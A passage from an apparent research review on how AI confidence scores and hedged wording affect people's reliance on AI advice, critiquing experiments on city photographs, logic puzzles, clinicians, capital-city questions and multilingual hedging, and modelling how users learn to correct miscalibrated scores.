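These results seem to conflict with Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment, in which a higher general level of confidence had no clear effect on switching. But in the dating experiment even the low scores were mostly above people's own accuracy, while in the photograph experiment some of the average scores were below it and others above. In the photograph experiment, raising the average from 60% to 70% increased adoption by about 16 points, and raising it to 80% added another 13. Participants in the dating experiment had also read a figure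 for the AI's accuracy at the start, while those in the photograph experiment saw no figure for how good the AI was except the displayed score.

### Did the scores say anything about single photographs?

Within each group, a photograph's score could be up to 15 points above or below the group's average. The team fixed the average and the range, but does not mention in its description of the design any link between higher scores and correct answers. If there was no link, the scores had no discrimination, so an answer displayed at 85% was no more likely to be correct than one displayed at 55%.

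This means participants could not have gained by following the high scores and ignoring the low ones, so the differences between groups must come from the general level of confidence alone. It also means that the "well-calibrated" AI was calibrated only on average. If its scores were spread evenly between 55% and 85% while its accuracy was 70% throughout, the typical gap between score and accuracy was 7.5 points, the same as for Srinivasan and Thomason's overconfident AI. By the same calculation, the gap for the overconfident AI in the photograph experiment was 10.8 points. The two versions therefore had fairly similar ECEs, yet people gave up many more right answers with the overconfident one. ECE ignores the direction of the error, which is what mattered to these users.

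The scores in the photograph experiment didn't help users tell which answers to doubt, so its estimate applies best to AIs whose confidence is too high and has little relation to whether a given answer is right. Results might differ for scores that are inflated but tend to be lower for wrong answers, because users could be more careful when a score is lower than usual.

### Few people noticed

After the ten practice photographs, participants said in a survey whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly. Random guessing would have given 33%.

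Participants had little evidence for judging the AI's confidence. Without feedback, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. If the two made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed on about half the photographs in every group, because the AI was equally accurate in all three. A participant would have had to know her own accuracy and do some arithmetic to infer from this that a score of 80% was too high. Even feedback on ten photographs would not have made the problem obvious, because an AI that shows 80% and is right 70% of the time gets seven answers right out of ten, one fewer than its scores imply. In a second experiment, the team told participants which way the AI's confidence erred, and most then recognised the error.

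Average trust in the confidence scores was also similar across the groups. On a seven-point scale, it was 4.9 with the underconfident AI, 5.1 with the calibrated one and 4.9 with the overconfident one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But the groups then behaved very differently, with adoption rates from 40% to 70%. A company could not have used these trust ratings to tell whether the AI's confidence was misleading its users.

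Because the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without scores, it cannot show whether inflated scores are worse than none, only that they are worse than scores with the right average. People with the overconfident AI were still more accurate than they had been alone. The stakes were low, and participants rated their familiarity with the three cities at only about 2.2 out of 5, so they may have accepted the AI's advice more readily than people would on a subject they knew well.

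A later experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that high scores also make some people more confident in their own answers. If that happened here, the adoption rates would understate the effect of the scores alone.

### Labels on logic puzzles

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which all 184 participants saw the same AI. The researchers sorted its individual answers by whether the confidence shown was well calibrated or miscalibrated. Well-calibrated confidence raised people's accuracy by 20 points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), while miscalibrated confidence raised it by only 2 (0 to 4). This effect appears much larger than the first experiment's, but it comes from comparing answers within one AI, not from comparing a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one.

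Participants solved 20 fairly hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. For each puzzle, they answered alone, rated their own confidence, and then saw the AI's answer with a label, in Italian, that described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on the other ten. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right, so the AI was much more accurate.

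Fregosi and colleagues called a puzzle calibrated if the AI gave right advice with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. Eight of the 20 puzzles were calibrated. Seven were miscalibrated, meaning the AI gave right advice with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence. The AI showed medium confidence on the other five.

| Advice | Label | Category in the experiment | Effect on someone who follows "high" and ignores "low" |
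|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Calibrated | Corrects any wrong first answer |
| Wrong | Low | Calibrated | No change |
| Right | Low | Miscalibrated | No change |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | Loses any right first answer |

Anyone who follows the labels must do better on the calibrated items, because the definition puts all the puzzles where following them helps into one category and all those where it hurts into the other. Suppose the eight calibrated items consist of four right and four wrong AI answers, and the seven miscalibrated ones of four right and three wrong, a split that fits the published statistics. A person who is right 26% of the time alone, follows every "high" and ignores every "low" gains 37 percentage points on the calibrated items and loses 11 on the miscalibrated ones. If that person instead ignores the labels and always takes the same AI's answer, the gain is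 24 points on the calibrated items and 31 on the supposedly harmful miscalibrated ones.

The gains of 20 and 2 points are what we would expect if people sometimes follow the labels. They do not measure the benefit of calibrating an AI, because calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one. If "high" meant 80%, a perfectly calibrated AI would get a fifth of its "high" answers wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues' scheme would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

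The scheme is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration. The paper equates miscalibration with poor metacognitive sensitivity, which is another name for poor discrimination. On the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate eight times and misleading seven times, barely better than chance. The calibrated items show what happens when labels perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and the miscalibrated items show what happens when the labels are exactly reversed. Participants could not tell the two kinds of item apart without knowing the answer to the puzzle.

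### Two results reported as four

The measures of bias have a related problem. Fregosi and colleagues define automation bias, their term for over-reliance, as

AB = odds(final answer wrong, AI wrong, first answer right) / odds(final answer right, AI wrong, first answer right)

This formula compares the right answers that people gave up after wrong advice with the right answers they kept. A matching formula measures conservatism bias, the paper's term for under-reliance. It looks at people whose first answer was wrong and compares the right advice they rejected with the right advice they accepted.

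| | Calibrated items | Miscalibrated items | High label | Medium label | Low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

Automation bias depends only on puzzles where the AI was wrong, and on those puzzles the "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" items are the same. Both categories therefore have a value of 0.46, with identical confidence intervals, and "calibrated" and "low confidence" both have 0.14. The paper nevertheless presents the effects of calibration and of high confidence as separate findings. For conservatism bias, "calibrated" matches "high confidence" and "miscalibrated" matches "low confidence", since right advice with a high label counts as calibrated. The values in each pair (0.54 and 0.53, 6.29 and 5.96) again describe the same answers. They probably differ slightly because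 the formula takes odds over all the items in a category, and the categories differ in size.

The label still had a substantial effect. When the figures are converted into approximate shares, people appear to have given up a right answer for wrong advice about 32% of the time when the label was high and 13% when it was low. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected right advice about 38% of the time when the label was high and 82% when it was low. The 82% is a large loss, because the AI was about twice as good at the puzzles as they were even when it showed low confidence.

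The effect of the label is less certain than one would expect from the number of participants, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels. If the three or so wrong answers with a high label happened to be more plausible than those with a low label, people would have accepted them more often anyway. Adding participants does not solve this problem, because it adds no puzzles. People accepted less wrong advice with the medium label than with the low label, which gives some reason for concern. Medium confidence may make people think harder, or the wrong answers on those puzzles may have been easier to spot. Giving different participants different labels for the same puzzle would have separated the two explanations.

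The puzzles also came in a fixed order. The researchers put no wrong or miscalibrated advice in the first three, so that participants would not lose trust in the AI immediately. Some of the right answers with suitable labels therefore came before participants had seen the AI fail, while every confident error came later. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and the differences between puzzles may have affected their results, and recommend random ordering in future studies.

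They also found that participants rated advice on calibrated items slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, and suggest that people may sense miscalibration without being able to say so. A simpler explanation is that people can often recognise the right answer to a logic puzzle once they see it. When that answer also had a high-confidence label, they had two reasons to call the advice useful, even if they had no sense of the AI's calibration. The label made a larger difference to the ratings, which were 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

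Fregosi and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that inflated confidence can sometimes improve decisions. The puzzle experiment can't settle that disagreement because it never raised an AI's confidence overall. The photograph experiment had fewer participants, but it is better evidence of how much more wrong advice people accept when an AI's scores are too high.

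### What happens with professionals?

Experiments with clinicians do not seem to have compared calibrated scores with inflated ones. Srinivasan and Thomason showed their overconfident AI only to laypeople, and the doctors in their study saw only a calibrated one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists confidence signals, explanations and feedback among the things that help clinicians match their trust to an AI's ability.

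The experiment closest to this question varied the level of confidence displayed. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When it showed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence did not significantly change their agreement, their trust or the time they took.

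If this asymmetry is real, an inflated score may harm clinicians mainly by removing a warning, because they slow down when they see low confidence and an overconfident AI rarely shows it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three current models that rated their confidence in a diagnosis from one to five. All three were overconfident when judged by how often a panel of dermatologists agreed with them. Their ratings averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 across 318 cases, and hardly fell on cases that the dermatologists themselves found uncertain. A clinic that sent patients to a human doctor whenever the model showed low confidence would miss many of the patients who most needed to see one.

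The breast cancer experiment also found slightly worse diagnostic performance with high confidence (a coefficient of −0.015, p = 0.020), which the paper attributes to over-reliance. This is weak evidence. The coefficient for low confidence was nearly six times as large (−0.087) but far from significant (p = 0.675). Both results can hold only if the standard error for low confidence was about thirty times that for high confidence, which is surprising for two conditions in the same experiment. High confidence also did not make the clinicians agree with the AI significantly more often, so it is unclear how over-reliance could have caused the decline.

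Inflated scores may affect professionals less because many of them rarely follow AI advice. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants whose first diagnosis was wrong switched to the AI's correct one in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The paper compares them with a general audience in an earlier study, who classified paintings by period and followed both right and wrong advice more readily. Likely reasons for the difference include the dermatologists' expertise and the higher stakes of medical decisions.

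In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement in their performance on average.

Even cautious people can accept wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms and often followed the AI when it was wrong. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had gone through a procedure meant to calibrate their trust still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, so they would have had little reason to question an inflated score.

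AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers received diagnostic suggestions and reasons from large language models. The researchers suggest that expertise may guard against persuasive but wrong reasons. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, but this does not necessarily mean that the confidence helped, because cases that are easy for a model may also be easy for a radiologist.

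Researchers could use an existing study design to test how an AI's calibration affects professionals. In a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), physicians examined each of eight chest X-rays alone, then saw simulated AI advice with an explanation and a confidence level, and then made a final diagnosis. Because the advice was simulated, researchers could show two groups the same advice and raise the displayed confidence for one of them.

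Even a modest effect could matter, because the dermatologists' net gain from the AI was small. They gained 139 right diagnoses by switching and lost 82, for a net gain of 57. If inflated scores increased their losses by 65%, as in the photograph experiment, and left their gains unchanged, they would lose about 135 right diagnoses, leaving a net gain of about 4. It is unknown whether dermatologists would respond to the scores as strongly as people sorting photographs of cities.

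## Do confident words work like confident numbers?

Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence percentage, so users have to judge from the wording how sure the AI is. Confident words raise reliance and doubtful words lower it, much as high and low scores do. The clearest difference appears when the AI gives no cue, because people treat an answer without one almost exactly like a confident answer.

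### Answers with no cue

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected the phrases that nine language models used most often to express certainty or doubt. They showed 25 people 106 questions each about obscure capital cities. Each question came with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. Rathi and colleagues later used this method in their own experiment.

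Participants relied on the AI 89% of the time when it expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain", 86% when it used a plain statement such as "The answer is", and 9.5% when it expressed doubt. Removing "I'm certain" from a wrong answer would therefore barely reduce reliance on it, and the AI has to express doubt to make people check.

These averages leave out phrases that fall between certainty and doubt, on which participants were divided.

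| Opening words | Share of participants who relied on the reply |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

The 44% for "I think it's" means that 11 of the 25 people found the phrase good enough to rely on, not that they read it as a 44% chance of being right. Each person accounts for four percentage points, and some of the differences between phrases are noise. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the published list, at 0% and 8%, while the same phrase with "I'm" got 20%. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to put down to chance, although a list of more than 100 phrases is bound to contain some odd pairs.

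The design probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because participants had almost no other information, could compare dozens of phrases, and could look up the answer without penalty. The finding about plain statements could also depend on the comparison, because someone who has just read 40 hedges may notice when a reply has none.

Experiments with numbers don't settle how people treat an answer that has no score. Showing scores made people follow the AI more in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment and less in Ma and colleagues'. A user who sees no score may assume that the AI has an average level of accuracy. But people usually say so when they doubt what they're asserting, so the user may instead read a plain answer like "It's Nouakchott" as confident.

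### The same words in other languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) and gave them 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants relied on strengtheners 55% of the time in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In English, the rate averaged 66% across the three groups, well below the 89% that Zhou and colleagues found with a similar task. The two experiments used different phrases and different kinds of participants, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the normal rate for English.

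The Japanese speakers relied on answers with every type of confidence wording, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in ordinary Japanese, so a phrase that translates as "I think" may convey less doubt than "I think" does in English. An AI that translated its hedges word for word would then give Japanese users a weaker warning.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate among confidently worded answers. They call the product the overreliance risk. For GPT-4o in Japanese, it is:

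P(user relies | strengthener) × P(answer is wrong | strengthener) = 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 0.117

Out of 100 Japanese answers with a strengthener, about 15 would be wrong, and users would rely on about 12 of those. Out of 100 such answers in English, users would rely on 7.5 wrong ones.

The multiplication assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This had to be true in the experiment, because participants never saw the answers, but real users can reject an answer that looks implausible. The reliance rate also comes from questions about capital cities, while the error rate comes from multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. People may be more or less willing to rely on an AI for a law question than for the capital of Kiribati.

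The overreliance risk in Japanese is almost 1.6 times the risk in English, but people's behaviour accounts for less than half of the difference. Reliance was 1.19 times as high, while GPT-4o's error rate was 1.32 times as high. The comparison also leaves out how often the AI uses strengtheners. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to say how sure it was, 53% of its German answers contained a strengthener, compared with at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying these shares by the overreliance risks gives 5.1 wrongly trusted confident answers per 100 answers in German and at most 4.8 in Japanese, which reverses their ranking.

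The product covers only answers with strengtheners, so it also excludes the harm that occurs when users discount hedges, such as when a Japanese user relies on a wrong answer despite its "I think". It also excludes reliance on wrong plain statements, even though people tend to accept plain statements without hesitation.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable error rate for confident wording in the models of late 2026. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibration underlies many language model failures, but its opening examples also come from GPT-4o. The closest current evidence is about the percentages that 2026 models state, which are off by almost nothing on some tasks and by 16 points or more on others. If a newer model were wrong in 5% of its confidently worded Japanese answers, and people relied on strengtheners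 as much as before, the risk would fall from 11.7% to 3.9%.

### What readers take from a whole answer

Real users see more than the first few words of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people full answers with explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions (from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2) or to trivia questions (from GPT-4o mini). The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

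In one set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and in another, 179 people read versions that described the AI as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right. They then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, to estimate what would happen if an AI's wording always matched it.

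| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's internal probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

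Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when given an ordinary explanation. They also overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered exam questions. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the full set of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so readers who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right on about 50% of both the full set and the selection. People who read its explanations had the largest calibration error.

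Three levels of wording conveyed much of the models' ability to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones. With matched wording, readers' discrimination was above chance by 62% to 77% of the models' own margin. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the best cut-offs.

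The content of the explanations also changed along with the wording. To produce a doubtful version, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and it sometimes gave reasons against its own answer. One short explanation began with doubts about answer A and ended by saying that D was correct. Readers could reasonably lose confidence in such an answer regardless of its opening words. A further experiment with 81 people used rewritten versions of the ordinary explanations and produced similar improvements, so the result is less likely to depend on one way of prompting.

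Length had a separate effect, with readers more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. But the long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences. Both were low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. A long answer that opens with "I'm not sure" therefore gives readers one cue to doubt it and another to trust it, while a percentage beside an answer stays the same however much text follows it.

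Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments about the AI, but not their own decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the AI's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the AI expressed doubt. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem with numerical scores.

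### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. The first of these groups saw only plain statements. For the second, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

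Expressing doubt had a much smaller effect than in the experiment on capital cities. People agreed with 81% of the AI's answers when all of them were plain. They agreed with 73% of hedged answers in the first-person group and 71% in the impersonal group. People without the AI reached the same answers 58% of the time, so plain answers raised agreement by about 22 points and hedged ones by 12 to 15. When people could read a full answer with sources, opening it with a hedge removed less than half of the answer's influence.

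The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| All answers plain | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
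| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. People who saw first-person hedges were still more accurate overall than people who saw only plain answers (72.8% against 63.9%). The hedges helped because they made people warier of the AI. It was wrong half the time, and most people could do better by searching the web.

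With a more accurate AI, the same hedges would lower people's accuracy, so an AI that is usually right should express doubt only where it has some reason to. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, hedges placed at random would help only while the AI was right less than 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be 57%. Both limits are rough because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error.

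The experiment is often cited to support the advice that an AI should express doubt in the first person, but its evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Agreement was significantly lower in the group that saw first-person hedges than in the group that saw only plain answers, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each hedged group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for plain ones, but the gap was larger with impersonal hedges (14 points, statistically significant) than with first-person hedges (6 points, which could be chance).

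One explanation is that first-person doubt makes people warier of the AI in general, while impersonal doubt makes them warier of the particular answer. The first-person group also resisted unhedged wrong answers more often than the all-plain group did (43.6% against 33.0%). They were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.36 in the impersonal group. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited a hard question or conflicting sources.

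If this explanation is right, whether first-person or impersonal hedges work better depends on the AI. General wariness is useful when an AI is unreliable throughout. When its hedges are well placed, users do better to doubt only the hedged answers, and impersonal wording may encourage that. A bare percentage has no grammatical person, so it doesn't involve this choice, although "I am 60% confident" and "there is a 60% chance" might also affect users differently.

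### How much doubt should the AI express?

People sometimes prefer less confident wording. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with suggestions from a language model. Wording that expressed medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than wording that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the suggestions were accurate.

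This seems to conflict with the preference for overconfident advisers that Price and Stone found, but the difference may come from the task. A Codenames clue can fit several words on the board, so a player may find "I'm sure" out of place and prefer a suggestion that leaves room for her own ideas. The students who chose between financial advisers had no ideas of their own to add. The Codenames result is easier to reconcile with Kim and colleagues, whose hedges, such as "I'm not sure", were closer to high uncertainty than to medium.

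The interpretation of this result depends on what "medium" meant, which a co-author's summary describes as "expressed in plain text". If that refers to suggestions with no marker of certainty or doubt, the experiment shows that plain statements beat both strengtheners and weakeners, but provides little evidence about moderate hedges such as "I think". If people also read plain statements as confident, as they did with the capital cities, then "medium" may have conveyed fairly high confidence. The experiment had only about 50 people at each level, and it also needs repeating on tasks where a suggestion is clearly right or wrong.

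### Words and numbers side by side

When an AI gives wrong advice, words and numbers appear to affect people by similar amounts. One way to compare them is to estimate how many people gave up an answer they would have got right alone. In the medical experiment, on the questions the AI got wrong, 64.7% of answers were right without the AI and 48.0% were right when it gave a wrong answer with an impersonal hedge. That is a loss of (64.7 − 48.0) / 64.7, or about 26% of the right answers. The table compares such estimates with those from the photograph and logic-puzzle experiments.

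| Task | Cue | Right answers lost with less confident advice | Right answers lost with more confident advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City photographs | Average score of 60% or 80% | 26% | 59% |
| Logic puzzles | "Low" or "high" label | 13% | 32% |
| Medical questions | Impersonal hedge or plain answer | 26% | 49% |
| Medical questions | First-person hedge or plain answer | 20% | 33% |

In every row of the table, people lost 1.7 to 2.5 times as many right answers when the advice was more confident. Some of this similarity may be luck, because the cues cover different ranges, the medical participants could search the web, and the photograph experiment compared separate groups while the others compared different answers seen by the same people. None of these experiments establishes which words have the same effect as which numbers. The table does suggest that replacing scores with words would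 not eliminate over-reliance, since people lost a third to a half of their right answers even when the AI gave a plain answer.

Words seem to do worse than numbers at separating high levels of confidence. Almost everyone in the capital-city experiment relied on "I'm quite sure" (92%), "I'm very certain" (96%) and "I'm extremely confident" (100%), so switching between these phrases would hardly change how users behave. If Claude Fable 5 introduced every answer it rated at 80% or above with "I'm confident", users could not see the large gap in accuracy between its answers rated in the 80s and those rated higher. Numbers at least show that gap, although people may not make full use of it.

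In the middle of the scale, people read the same words differently. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, cite earlier evidence that people agree as a population on how to interpret phrases such as "probably". But individuals vary, and in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the average correlation between two people's confidence ratings across the different wordings and lengths was about 0.55 for exam questions and 0.34 for trivia. NATO tried to solve this problem in intelligence reports by defining "likely" as 60% to 90%, but readers often depart from such definitions even when they have them at hand.

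Because readers interpret the same words differently, it is hard to say when verbal confidence is miscalibrated. If an AI says "I think it's" and is right 60% of the time, the phrase may be well calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another. An AI developer could correct a score of 80% to 70% for everyone, but no single change of wording would be right for all readers, especially across languages.

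Designers already treat verbal and numerical confidence as interchangeable. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, lists "I am 60% confident that…" alongside "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and cites Kim and colleagues, who tested no percentages. The two phrases could easily lead to different decisions. A user who has a 30% chance of answering correctly alone, and no time to check, should accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right. She can see that from the percentage, but "I'm not sure" might lead her to reject the answer.

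No experiment, including those from 2026, seems to have compared words and numbers directly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) instead studied how finely to show uncertainty within an answer. We don't yet know whether people shown the same AI's answers would accept more wrong ones when they are labelled "I'm sure" or "95%", or whether people notice inflated words more or less easily than inflated scores. A user can in principle check a claim of 95% by counting errors, but "I'm sure" gives no error rate to compare the count with.

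## How fast do users learn to correct a score that is consistently off?

People can learn to correct an inflated score within about 50 answers if they find out after each one whether the AI was right and the score separates right answers from wrong ones very well. In experiments with less informative scores, people corrected the score only partly or not at all, even with plenty of feedback. Without feedback, they have little to learn from except how often the AI agrees with them.

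### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

Participants learned fastest in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, where 200 people saw confidence scores that were standard, too high, too low or reversed. They found out after each of the 50 rounds whether the AI had been right, but nobody told them that it was right only half the time or how its scores worked.

| Scores | Correct judgments, rounds 1 to 10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41 to 50 |
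|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong claims in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. In the last ten rounds they also accepted 92% of its correct claims, so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

The standard group improved almost as much, so much of the improvement had nothing to do with miscalibration. Every group first had to learn that the score was useful. Anyone who accepted the standard AI's claims when the score was above 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the start, but participants were right only 62% of the time at first, perhaps because they were trying to count the dots.

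The difference between the standard and overconfident groups is a better measure of how much overconfidence hurt performance. It was seven points in the first ten rounds and had disappeared by the last ten. The early difference was small because participants were not yet using the scores much. Someone who always accepted claims with scores above 50%, and guessed at exactly 50%, would have been right only about 75% of the time with the overconfident AI.

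### How belief changes after each outcome

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that gives each participant a baseline trust, b, and a sensitivity to the score, w. The model uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, about 0.85 for 70% and about 2.20 for 90%. If c is the displayed score and v is the participant's belief that the claim is right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c / (1 − c))

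A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 treats every score as accurate. A higher b makes the participant more inclined to believe every claim. If w = 0, the score has no effect, and if w is negative, a high score makes the participant less inclined to believe the claim.

After each round, the participant compares the outcome g (1 if the claim was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the belief v. The difference, called the prediction error, changes both quantities:

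new b = b + α_b · (g − v)

new w = w + α_w · (g − v) · ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of each change and can differ between right and wrong claims. The rule is a version of Rescorla–Wagner, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to explain conditioning.

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a claim shown at 70%, the log-odds of belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18, which is a belief of 0.77. Suppose the claim turns out to be wrong, so that the prediction error is −0.77. In the overconfident condition, the average learning rates after a wrong claim were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The new values are therefore

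b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25

w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66

and belief in the next claim shown at 70% is 0.69.

One error also lowers belief at every other score, because b applies to all of them. The last column of the table adds a second outcome, a correct claim shown at 90%. The learning rates for that outcome were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w.

| Displayed score | Belief at the start | After a wrong claim at 70% | After a right claim at 90% as well |
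|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

When a claim turns out to be right, the participant regains most of the lost trust in high scores but very little in a score of 50%. After repeated right and wrong claims, the participant therefore learns to accept high scores and reject middling ones, and trust can recover after a short run of errors.

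Learning about all the scores at once helps explain how quickly users adjust. The overconfident AI showed 70% in only about three of the 50 rounds, too few to learn about that score separately. In the model, it would take four wrong claims in a row at 70% to bring a user's belief in that score below one half, but errors at 50% and 60% also lower that belief.

In the overconfident condition, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 by the last round, and w rose to nearly 3. This implies that the score at which participants were equally inclined to accept and reject a claim rose from around 30% to about 66%, still below the best cut-off of about 75%.

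With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong claims than after right ones. The opposite was true with the underconfident AI, where the learning rate was 0.51 after right claims and 0.14 after wrong ones. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give the most weight to the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias.

The model matched 75% of participants' decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Steyvers do not compare it with simpler explanations, such as participants trying a cut-off and moving it after mistakes. Participants who did this would make similar decisions without forming a belief about how likely a claim was to be right. This matters outside the experiment because a user with her own answer needs to compare the AI's chance of being right with her own.

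### When a high score means a wrong answer

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 68% of wrong claims and only 51% of right ones, which is worse than guessing. Li and Steyvers counted participants as having learned if they were right more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds. By this standard, 44% of the reversed group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. The true share of people who didn't learn may be closer to half, because someone guessing has about a 13% chance of passing.

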